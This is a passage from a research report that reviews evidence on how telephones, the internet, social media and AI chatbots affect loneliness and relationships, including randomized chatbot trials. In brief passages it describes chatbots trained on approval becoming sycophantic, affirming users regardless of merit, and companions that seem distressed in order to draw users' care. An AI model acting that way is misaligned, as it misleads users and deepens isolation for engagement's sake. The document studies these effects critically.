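By 1998 most of the harm had faded. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) analysed a third questionnaire, with data on 208 members of the 93 families in the full project. After the first 12 to 18 months, heavier use was no longer associated with growing loneliness, and it was associated with falling depressive symptoms. Of the earlier harmful links, only the one with stress remained. Kraut suggested that going online had become "just another thing on their to-do list" (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001).

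The team also recruited 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and reported both studies in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002). This time they planned an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the computer-buying households would get free internet service and the other half would get $225. Within six months, however, 84% of the households that got money had gone online, compared with 94% of those that got the service. If being online changed loneliness by 0.1 SD, this 10-point difference in access would produce a difference of only 0.01 SD between the groups, and detecting that would take about 160,000 people in each group. The team dropped the comparison and treated everyone as one panel.

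In this panel, heavier users' social circles grew, both in Pittsburgh and farther away. They also began spending more time face to face with family and friends, and came to trust people slightly more. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall. But heavier users also became more stressed, knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there.

Among extraverts, heavier internet use was associated with falling loneliness and rising self-esteem, while among introverts it was associated with rising loneliness and falling self-esteem. The researchers called this pattern "rich get richer", and it counts against the compensation hypothesis. People with little support from family and friends were somewhat more likely to use the internet to meet new people, but they did not benefit more from being online than others did.

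Kiesler and colleagues thought the results had changed mainly because the internet had changed. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so people who once had hardly any relatives to email could now write to a sister or a cousin. Instant messaging had also spread, and there was much more practical and local information online. Science News' *The Social Net* reported that Jonathan Gershuny, who studies how people spend their time, suspected that the internet "makes going out more efficient". Fischer similarly found that people used the telephone to arrange gatherings.

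Two other explanations concern the families themselves. They had unusually strong social ties at the start, so they had more to lose than most people. They may also have learned to use the internet better. Following the same people can't separate their growing experience from changes in the internet. But the 1998 recruits were a new group, and their results resembled the first families' later results, which makes a change in the internet more likely. This evidence isn't decisive, because the first group also included more teenagers and computer novices.

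### The dispute over lost confidants

Soon afterwards, a national survey seemed to show that close relationships had collapsed. In 1985 and 2004, the General Social Survey asked American adults to name the people with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006), in *Social Isolation in America*, reported that the average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08 and the share who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%. The internet was an obvious possible cause because Americans had started using it between the two surveys.

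Fischer, the sociologist who had studied the early telephone, doubted that any such collapse had happened. *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (Fischer, 2009) compared the result with other questions in the same survey series. In 2002, only 5% of respondents had no friend or relative close enough to discuss personal problems with, even though that question excluded colleagues and relatives in the same household. Of those who supposedly named nobody in 2004, 80% said they kept in touch with at least three people outside work and home.

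The 2004 answers also looked odd among people who are rarely isolated. Fischer picked out respondents who were married, had postgraduate degrees and struck the interviewer as friendly. In the 1980s, all 102 such respondents had named at least one confidant. In 2004, 18% of the 88 in this group named nobody, not even their spouse.

Fischer suggested that some respondents may have named nobody to avoid more questions. Just before the question about confidants, interviewers had asked which organisations people belonged to, then asked for the address of one organisation and the telephone number of one of its leaders, which may have taught some respondents that answers brought more questions. But people who belonged to no organisation, and so were not asked the follow-ups, also named nobody about four times as often as in 1987. Fischer therefore also considered a technical error. If 20% of the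 1985 respondents had been wrongly recorded as naming nobody, the share naming nobody would have been 27.1%, close to the 25.0% in the unweighted 2004 data. The simulation fit less well elsewhere, with 15.4% of people naming five confidants when the actual figure was 6.7%.

McPherson and colleagues had warned in 2006 that their data might overstate isolation. They later lowered the share of respondents who named nobody to 22.6%, after the survey's staff found 41 miscoded interviews, but maintained in *Models and marginals* (2009) that any plausible model of the data showed a downward trend. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin then found that the number of confidants people reported in 2004 depended strongly on who interviewed them, according to an abstract that Lewis (2013) reprinted in *Buddy system*. Interviewers had a motive to record fewer names because each name meant more questions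 to ask.

The near-tripling of isolation is therefore very unlikely to be real, though a smaller loss may be. In a separate survey, Pew Research Center (2009) also found that people named about a third fewer confidants than in 1985, but only 6% of adults had nobody to confide in and nobody especially significant in their lives. Mobile phone owners and people active online had larger networks, contrary to what displacement predicts, but sociable people may have been keener to get phones and go online.

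### Facebook reaches the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in waves before admitting the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used these waves as a natural experiment, matching the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time at different colleges. Suppose Facebook reaches college A between two rounds of the survey, and college B after the second round. Depression rises from 25% to 28% of students at A, and from 24% to 25% at B. The estimated effect of Facebook is the rise at A minus the rise at B, or two percentage points. Looking at changes within each college removes lasting differences between the two, such as a heavier workload at A. Subtracting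 B's rise removes the effect of anything that affected students everywhere, such as a recession.

The estimate would still be wrong if students at A had already been getting worse faster than students at B, so the three economists ran a version that gave each wave of colleges its own trend. In another check, they compared students at the same college in the same survey round who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

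Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD on an index. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a two-percentage-point rise in depression, from a base of 25%. The effect was largest among students who might feel they compared badly with others, such as those who lived off campus, had less money or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. The economists think Facebook harmed students mostly by making it easier for them to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

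Students' friendships may not have suffered. A student could see friends as often as before and still feel worse after learning about a party they had missed. Early Facebook was also very different from today's social media. It had no feed of content and no general photo sharing, according to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog.

### Broadband in Germany and Britain

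After reunification in 1990, East Germany badly needed telephone lines. The state telephone company gave 213 areas, with about 11% of East German households, a modern fibre network called OPAL. Ten years later, households in these areas couldn't get broadband, because DSL, the standard German broadband technology, ran on copper wires and didn't work over OPAL. The company hadn't had broadband in mind when it chose OPAL.

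Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann (2014), in *Surfing Alone?*, used this mistake to estimate broadband's effect on social capital. They combined German survey questions on theatre, cinema, volunteering, politics and time with friends and relatives into one index. By 2008, people in OPAL areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband than other East Germans, and their index had fallen by 0.113 SD relative to the others since 2001. If the missing broadband caused the whole gap, broadband must have raised the index by about 0.113 ÷ 0.08, or 1.4 SD, among people whose access depended on the cable. Their own estimate is about 1.3 SD.

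That is too large to take literally. The division magnifies any error in the 0.113 more than tenfold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a modest negative effect to an enormous positive one. The economists got more precise results by following people across all of Germany as they acquired broadband, and there the index rose by only about 0.05 SD. Only one component, socialising with friends and relatives, appeared to fall, though not by enough to rule out chance.

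The natural experiment passed several checks. Living in an OPAL area did not predict who had dial-up internet in 2000, and social capital was no lower there in 2001. Deutsche Telekom, which inherited the OPAL network, supplied the cable data and part of the funding.

Britain's telephone network created a similar natural experiment. Engineers laid it out in the 1930s, when the length of the wire between a house and its local exchange did not affect calls. Broadband signals fade along copper, so people who lived close to the exchange later got much faster internet. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues compared people at different distances from the exchange in panel surveys from 1997 to 2017 (*Broadband Internet and social capital*, 2022).

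Geraci and colleagues found that once broadband became common, after 2005, civic participation fell faster among people who lived nearer the telephone exchange. Living 1.8 km closer made someone 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations, and 7.8% less likely to take part in volunteering organisations. They found no significant effect on people's relationships with friends. They also found that distance had not affected trends in social capital before fast internet arrived.

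Geraci and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why civic life suffered in Britain but not in Germany. In the early 1990s, Germans were more involved in their communities than Britons. When broadband arrived, Germans more often used it to take part in local affairs and keep in touch with people, while Britons used it more for entertainment and shopping. If this explanation is right, broadband helped people do more of what they already wanted to do. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that earlier habits led to the different outcomes.

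The results may also conflict less than they seem to. In Britain the internet reduced membership of organisations, whereas the German index includes cinema trips, for which the internet is useful. The British data also continue to 2017, eight years after the German data end. Evidence from within Germany is also mixed. Geraci and colleagues cite work in which fast internet lowered voter turnout there, though Bauernschuster and colleagues found no such fall in the east.

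Neither team found clear evidence that broadband hurt close friendships. In Britain, the losses were in the looser ties of clubs and volunteering. This pattern resembles Ling's bounded solidarity, although the broadband users were mostly at home on a computer rather than out with a phone.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied another form of trust. 3G was the first generation of mobile network fast enough for most people to use the web comfortably on a phone. The economists combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As in the Facebook study, they compared changes in places that got the technology at different times. Because frequent lightning slows the spread of mobile networks, they could also use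 differences in coverage that had nothing to do with local politics.

Confidence in government fell as 3G spread, but only where the state did not censor the internet. Among those places, the fall was larger where the state censored newspapers and television. In places with 3G, people's beliefs about corruption also responded more to actual scandals. Some of the loss of confidence was probably justified, then, because people were finding out about wrongdoing that had already been going on. We cannot tell from the study whether people also lost trust in strangers or neighbours.

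### Paying people to leave

Natural experiments are rare and seldom involve the exact product researchers want to study. An abstention trial lets researchers choose the product, but they can study only what happens when people stop using it. Researchers have since used the same design for a trial of AI assistants.

The best-known example is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they asked Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly offered each person either $102 or nothing. The main comparison covered about 1,660 people who would have accepted less than $102. Only those offered $102 were paid to leave, but because the offer was random, the two groups were equally willing to leave, on average.

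Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. Twenty years earlier, the Pittsburgh families had given up television time when they went online. Among those who left Facebook, an index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD, with the clearest improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety rather than in loneliness. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised, and many used Facebook less after the trial ended.

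Allcott and a larger team ran two more trials before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, and published the results on mood in 2026. This time the control group also left, but only for the first of the six weeks, so everyone in the comparison had agreed to leave and had spent some time away. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook for all six weeks, and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. These effects are smaller than in 2018, but the larger sample makes the estimates more precise.

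Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader restriction in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones*. They had 467 people install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started two weeks later than the rest and served as the control group until then. Mental health, well-being and sustained attention all improved during the block, and people spent more time socialising in person, exercising and outdoors.

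The team also reported that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but the comparison with the control group is much better evidence of the block's effect. If the block did nothing and each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 87.5% of participants would still improve on at least one. Many participants did not keep the block on for the full two weeks, so the results understate its effect on those who do.

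### When everyone leaves at once

A trial that pays one person to leave Facebook can misjudge how much Facebook matters to a group's friendships. Suppose a choir arranges its evenings out in a Facebook group. If one singer leaves for a month, the others go on posting there and the singer misses the drinks, whereas if the whole choir left, someone would send round a text message and nobody would miss anything. The trial would then overstate Facebook's importance to the choir's friendships. A trial could also understate it, because someone who leaves alone may still hear all the news from friends who stayed, which wouldn't be possible if those friends left too.

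Braghieri and colleagues make this point about earlier abstention trials, including the one Braghieri worked on. How much people use a network depends on how much their friends use it, and friends' use can affect someone who never logs in. The college study captures these effects because Facebook arrived for a whole campus at once. Its estimate of harm, 0.085 SD, is almost the same size as the 0.09 SD gain from leaving Facebook in 2018. But the two studies used different measures, on people of different ages, with very different versions of Facebook, so the similarity may not mean that effects between users are small.

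Researchers could get closer to an answer by paying whole halls of residence or school year groups to leave a platform together, though they would need many such groups. They could also question the friends and relatives who stay on the platform, for example by asking a grandmother whether she minds no longer receiving photographs. Trials usually don't collect this information.

People who need a network most may not take part. About 40% of the Facebook users in the 2018 trial wanted at least $102 to leave, so they were not in the main comparison. A Filipino mother in London who follows her children's lives through Facebook would probably ask for far more. Participants may also report feeling better because they know what the researchers are testing and expect to feel better, or because they have earned some money.

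The trials that Braghieri and colleagues reviewed lasted between one and twelve weeks. That is long enough for mood to change, but perhaps not for people to make new friends or find other ways to stay in touch with old ones. In Pittsburgh, the heaviest users looked worse off for more than a year before the pattern changed.

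## Which findings about earlier technologies carry over to conversational AI

Americans who got telephones kept visiting their friends. Whether this is good evidence that people with chatbots will too depends on why the visits continued. Philosophers and statisticians have studied when a finding from one setting holds in another, partly because governments often copy programmes that worked elsewhere.

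### Why a result can fail to repeat

A programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, provided extra food for children and taught mothers how to feed them better. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh then copied the Tamil Nadu programme. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas it covered as elsewhere, although carers in those areas had learned some of what they were taught.

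Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, uses this case to show what the copy lacked. Bangladeshi families often gave a child the project's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. Men did the shopping, and mothers-in-law ran the household when they lived with the family, so many mothers who had taken the lessons could not act on them. Knowledge and extra food may well improve children's diets in both countries, but only where the food adds to the child's usual share and the person with the knowledge decides what the child eats.

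This suggests a test for the findings about telephones, mobile phones and the internet. However good the original study was, a finding carries over only if the conditions its mechanism depended on still hold. Cartwright adds that very different things can sometimes do the same job, so a chatbot need not resemble a telephone for a finding about telephones to apply.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, put the problem in mathematical terms. Suppose researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If it has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

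effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Suppose the treatment adds 2 points for people under 40 and 6 for everyone else. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 40, the average effect there is 3.2 points. If only 40% of New Yorkers are under 40, the average effect there is 4.4 points.

The same adjustment can go wrong if the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. New Yorkers might have better skills because they are older, which would change the effect, or because they learn languages younger, which would not. Researchers can't tell which from the skill scores, so they need to know how the difference came about. Between the telephone and the chatbot, both the users and the machine have changed, and adjusting for differences in users cannot correct for the change in the machine.

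The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a shortcut, which Khosrowi (2019) explains with a medical case in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin, causes liver cancer in animals. Many of the people exposed to it also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, so scientists could not simply attribute their cancers to the toxin. Steel suggests comparing animals and humans at a late stage of the process that any effect on cancer must pass through. If the toxin affects that stage in humans, differences at earlier stages matter much less.

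Roughly, telephone calls became cheap, people made more of them and so spoke more to friends and relatives, and those relationships stayed strong. That outcome depended on contact with other people, so the first thing to check about a chatbot is whether using it more also means speaking to people more.

### Who is at the other end

A telephone call gives two people contact with each other, so more use of the telephone meant more human contact by telephone, almost by definition. A call could replace a visit, as people feared in 1926, but it would still be human contact.

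When a woman spends ten minutes with an AI companion, nobody gets any human contact from that time. If she would otherwise have phoned her brother, he may also miss a call he would have enjoyed, and a survey of chatbot users would not include him. Neither of them loses anything if she would otherwise have watched television. She might even phone him afterwards because talking to the companion had calmed her. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites users who report that companions help them rehearse ways of coping and stay steady with other people. More use of a companion can therefore go with more human contact, less or the same amount. Researchers have to measure which occurs, whereas using a telephone largely meant human contact because the device was designed to connect people.

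Radio and television had no friend at the other end either, and much internet use consists of reading or watching. AI companions differ because they can ask how someone's day went and respond to the answer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features that may encourage attachment, such as replying, seeming to understand and being available at any hour. Companions have all seven, at least in part. People lack two of them, since they are not always available and they sometimes judge. The comparison leaves out things only people can do, such as bring a meal or remember knowing the user's grandmother, so it doesn't show that companions are better company than people. It does suggest that companions could compete with people on occasions when television could not, such as when someone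 wants to talk about their day.

People who use an AI intermediary still communicate with another person, but the AI composes the words. *Rethinking Communication in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes AI as a communicator from AI as a mediator.

As with the ghostwritten apology, people take a message partly as evidence about the sender. Suppose half of a woman's acquaintances care about her. When she falls ill, 90% of those who care send a warm message, and so do 20% of those who don't. About 82% of the warm messages she receives then come from people who care. If AI makes such messages so easy to write that 70% of those who don't care send one, the figure falls to 56%. Messages from people who care become weaker evidence of it, even if they write every word themselves.

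This would matter a lot for Jamaican link-up, where the purpose of a 19-second call was often just the contact. Software could send "how are you?" to all 95 names in a phone every Sunday, but a recipient who knew that would learn little from the message. But people have long bought greeting cards with printed verses, and recipients don't seem to mind that someone else wrote the verse. They value that the sender chose and posted the card. People may come to treat AI-written messages the same way, though telephone invitations took about a generation to become acceptable.

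### Training on approval, and the range of tasks

Telephones transmit criticism as clearly as praise, but companies train chatbots partly on approval. Raters or users compare replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) describes companion systems as "continuously adapting to user feedback" in a way that deepens the relationship.

Someone who has quarrelled with a sister might ask a chatbot who was right. One reply agrees with the user, and another suggests ringing the sister to hear her side. The user may well prefer the first, and rates the replies long before anyone can tell how the advice affected the relationship. The sister has no chance to rate them. Training on many such ratings can produce sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user whether or not that is warranted.

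Companies can train chatbots against sycophancy, but their incentives to do so are mixed. De Freitas notes that companion apps typically make their money from engagement. But where users pay a flat subscription, long chats use computing power without bringing in more revenue. Telephone managers disliked gossip for much the same reason. Social media feeds also adapt to what holds people's attention, so this adaptability distinguishes chatbots from the telephone more than from recent social media.

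Chatbots also help with far more tasks than a map or a search for train times. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier technologies also let people do things without other people's help, but general-purpose AI may extend this to many more activities.

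The range of questions a technology can answer matters because people often have several reasons to call the same person. Imagine a student who has five kinds of question for a parent, about cooking, money, health, laundry and forms. If each kind independently has a 30% chance of prompting a call in a given week, the chance of at least one call is 83%. That chance falls only to 76% if a recipe website takes over the cooking questions, but to 30% if an assistant takes over four of the five kinds. The student may start calling for no particular reason, and those calls could be better, but someone has to think of making them.

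### Seven findings and what they predict

The table applies the test to seven findings about the telephone, mobile phone, internet and social media. The predictions are this report's own inferences and do not appear in the original studies.

| Earlier finding | Mechanism | What it depends on | Does that still hold? | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users turned a business tool to sociability | People wanted company, and the line carried any kind of talk | A device that handles personal talk as easily as business, and a company that cannot stop it | Companions: yes, and companies already sell them for this. Intermediaries: partly, when drafting a message turns into talking about it. Assistants: yes, except that companies can retrain them | Personal talk with assistants grows even where companies promote work, unless they train against it |
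| Existing ties grew stronger | Contact with friends and relatives became cheaper | A friend or relative at the other end | Companions: no. Intermediaries: yes, if recipients still value the messages. Assistants: only indirectly, for example by helping to plan a dinner | Companions do not in themselves increase contact with friends. Intermediaries increase messages more than closeness |
| The inner circle tightened | People had limited attention, and phones kept their favourites within reach | Limited attention and a favourite who is always available | Companions: yes, but the favourite may be a machine. Intermediaries: less so, since each message takes less attention. Assistants: only when people confide in them | Heavy companion users confide less in the people closest to them |
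| Obligations reached more relatives | Cheap calls and transfers let more people ask for help and give it | Relatives with something to give, who feel bound to answer | Companions: no. Intermediaries: yes. Assistants: no, but they can replace relatives' advice, though not their money | Relatives ask each other for less advice but about as much money |
| People had fewer reasons to ask strangers | A phone answered questions that a passer-by used to answer | A machine that is easier to ask than a person | Companions: yes, for personal advice. Intermediaries: mixed, since translation can start conversations. Assistants: yes, for many more questions | Small requests become rarer among friends, colleagues and relatives as well as strangers |
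| Early harm faded | Friends and relatives came online | Each new user makes other people easier to reach | Companions: no. Intermediaries: slightly, for example in arranging meetings. Assistants: no | Any harm from companions does not fade merely because more people have them |
| Abstaining brought small gains | Leaving freed time, and some of it went to other people | Use that takes time from people, and people to go back to | Companions: yes, for users with friends. Intermediaries: hardly, since people must write their own messages. Assistants: partly, since tasks take longer but people may ask for help | Average gains are small, and isolated companion users gain least or lose |

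The sociability prediction has some support in how people use chatbots. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes users who begin with homework help and slide into emotional disclosure in the same chat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, also note that people who first use chatbots for tasks may come to use them socially. The 1.9% figure suggests that this shift is still small by volume, although someone who mostly asks for recipes can still have one conversation that matters. Telephone managers could scold customers for gossiping but couldn't make the line unsuitable for it, whereas an AI company can train its assistant to keep personal conversations short or to suggest calling a friend.

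The inner-circle prediction rests on the stable calling patterns that Saramäki and colleagues found among students. Suppose someone does 40% of their confiding with a partner, 20% with a sister and 10% with a friend. If a companion took first place and the share for each rank stayed the same, the partner would drop to 20% and the sister to 10%. But Saramäki's team measured telephone calls, and nobody knows whether a chatbot takes a place in the ranking as a person does. People may instead confide in the chatbot on top of confiding in everyone else as much as before.

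Obligations are harder to predict than the table suggests. A companion can't lend Keisha money for books, but it can seem to need something from her. De Freitas argues that users may want to look after a companion that appears distressed, and that this could reduce the care they give people. If so, some users will feel new obligations that companies designed.

I am most confident in the prediction about early harm. In Pittsburgh, relatives became easier to reach once they had email. A sister who gets an AI companion becomes no easier to reach, and becomes harder to reach if she spends her evenings with it. Widespread use could therefore make matters worse. Harm could still fade for other reasons. For example, users may learn what companions are good for, and similar learning was one of the rival explanations for the Pittsburgh result.

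It is plausible that people who can ask a machine will make fewer small requests of each other, but this prediction has the weakest historical basis. It rests on one survey correlation and one study of a campus errand. The earlier studies give no usable estimate of how much such a change would affect loneliness or trust.

There is also a limit to how well researchers can check preconditions in advance. In Khosrowi's example, free bed nets prevent malaria if people hang them over their beds but not if they fish with them. Where nobody has had a net, statistics can't show which people will do. A trial there would answer the question but make the earlier studies unnecessary. Khosrowi suggests asking local people what they would do with a net. For AI, the equivalent is fieldwork like Horst and Miller's in Jamaica. Several of these predictions were also made after researchers had tested them,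 so their agreement with the results should count for less.

### Another technology panic, or a new kind of case

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of American children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Worry about radio has since almost disappeared.

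The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with this case and offers an explanation of why such alarms keep returning. In her account, a society first becomes worried about a new technology, often because it occupies children's time. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory connecting the new technology with earlier ones, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they finish, attention moves to a newer technology.

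In each cycle, researchers also tend to start by asking whether the technology harms people in general. They ask only later which people it harms, which uses are harmful, and whether people who already have problems are more likely to seek it out. AI research seems to be moving the same way. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, call for explanations with many causes instead of one.

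Orben's account of past panics doesn't support the conclusion that present fears are mistaken. In it, worries about a technology end because people move on to the next one, so the end of a panic is little evidence of whether the worries were justified. And Facebook's arrival did make college students' mental health somewhat worse. Some writers still conclude from past panics that present fears are mistaken. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, argued that alarmist rhetoric about generative AI "inevitably proves false". Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* applied a similar argument to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

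Orben thinks each new technology has more in common with earlier ones than people notice, which is a reason to draw on history. But she also writes that the future is often too different from the past for us to predict what a new technology will do. She recommends studying what technologies allow people to do, so that lessons from one can inform research on the next. Testing each mechanism separately is one way to do this. She doesn't treat repeated panics as a reason to wait for conclusive evidence, because by the time it arrives, a technology may be so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

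Others hold that AI breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The MIT Media Lab essay *We need to prepare for addictive intelligence* says that AI companions have "a new form of allure". De Freitas claims more specifically that companions provoke unusually strong attachment, and notes that reviews of earlier technologies found no conclusive evidence that any of them reliably reduced loneliness. If companions reliably reduced loneliness for months, that would be a good reason to treat them as new. In an introduction in the newsletter After Babel, Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch also write of "a new phase" in young people's relationship with technology, but part of their case is continuity, since many of the companies building social chatbots for children also built social media.

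The review essay *Communicating through or communicating with* suggests that media history can still help if scholars stop thinking of a medium as only a channel between people. That seems right for AI intermediaries, whose predecessors include the secretary who drafted a letter and the friend who suggested what to say. Media history seems less helpful for AI companions. It explains a lot about how people come to use a device for company, but the reassuring findings about the telephone depended on that company being human.

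## Trials that assign people to talk with a chatbot

To find out whether AI companions make people more or less lonely, researchers have randomly assigned people to chat with an AI system or do something else, then compared the groups. The results seem to conflict. People became less lonely in some trials and lonelier in the largest one, while several others detected no change.

### Relief within fifteen minutes

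The best-known favourable result comes from very short conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. For 15 minutes, some chatted with an AI companion called Jessie, some typed to another participant, some watched YouTube and some sat alone without a device. Another group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person.

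On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who knew they were chatting with the AI, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who chatted with a person by text. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who sat alone. It fell by 3 points among people who watched YouTube, but that change could be due to chance. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), repeats the claim that only talking with another person worked as well as the chatbot.

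That claim rests on 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. A comprehension check had excluded about half of the recruits, though the results held when the team included them. The team's averages and test statistics are consistent with typing to a person reducing loneliness by anywhere from about 7 points more than the chatbot did to about 6 points less. The chatbot's lead over YouTube was under 4 points and could also be due to chance. The person was a stranger doing a paid online task, so the trial does not compare Jessie with a close friend or relative.

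Jessie seems to have helped mainly by making people feel heard, meaning they felt that someone received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, in a further experiment a useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic bot had a small effect, and a bot that was helpful, friendly and empathetic had the largest effect. People benefited more than they expected. Before chatting with Jessie, they predicted that they would score about 44 afterwards on a measure of loneliness and disconnection, but they scored about 34.

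The team also had people chat with a companion every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after the sessions, but the benefits did not build up from one session to the next. De Freitas has since described the relief as acute and not durable.

### A fellow student, a diary and word games

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues ran with 296 first-semester university students. Every day, some students texted a randomly chosen first-year, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but chatting with Sam didn't reduce their loneliness any more than journaling did.

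Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li thinks this may explain the result, because people feel they matter when they can support someone else.

De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person first, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. Because of the meeting, we can't tell whether a text from a person does more good than the same text from a machine. But a university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme that pairs students up would want to count that meeting as part of the scheme, along with the chance for students to meet again in person.

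Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company or support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

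Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, for example by attributing consciousness to it, were more likely to say that chatting with it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Yet they scored no higher than other Replika users on a questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed a benefit the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked Replika and rated it generously.

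Both trials were too small to rule out effects that would matter across a population. A simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD with the 155 people who finished Guingrich and Graziano's trial, and about 0.4 SD with Li's groups of roughly 100 students. Paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 improved their well-being by 0.09 SD, an effect too small for either trial to detect reliably.

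### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest trial could detect much smaller effects, and its results were bad for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days. People in this group could choose the tool and talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants.

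By the end, people in the conversation group were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time with friends and family. But they enjoyed talking to the AI and rated their personal conversations with it as more pleasant than the control group did.

The three economists had set out rival predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Daily conversations with a chatbot might help people sort out their feelings, or lead them to dwell on their problems. The conversations might also make people readier to see friends, or take the place of friends. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in both cases. The team is unlikely to have picked out a few bad results from many, because it had chosen its outcomes in advance and planned to correct for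 testing several of them.

A trial this large could find a statistically significant effect even if chatbots made people only slightly lonelier. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If all 12,365 finished, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.05.

The comparison also includes people who ignored the instruction, so it understates the effect of the conversations. Suppose 60% of the conversation group regularly talked to an AI about personal matters, and so did 10% of the control group. The instruction would then have changed the behaviour of half the conversation group. If it had no effect on the other half, the average effect on the half whose behaviour changed would be twice the average difference between the groups.

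Lost time is unlikely to explain the solitary dinners, because a brief chat leaves most of the evening free. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone less inclined to go out. The researchers could not check this because they never saw the conversations, but trials of sycophantic advice have since examined it more directly. Thinking about one's worries every day might also lower a person's mood without any AI. A third group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have helped to separate that effect from the effect of the chatbot.

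The finding does match Zhao and colleagues' result that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely.

### Making a chatbot warmer by degrees

In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, everyone talked to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates, and they varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship.

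As a language model works out a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk's team used example prompts to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that captures the difference between inviting a relationship and avoiding one. They then added some multiple of it, λ, to the activations while the model was writing:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

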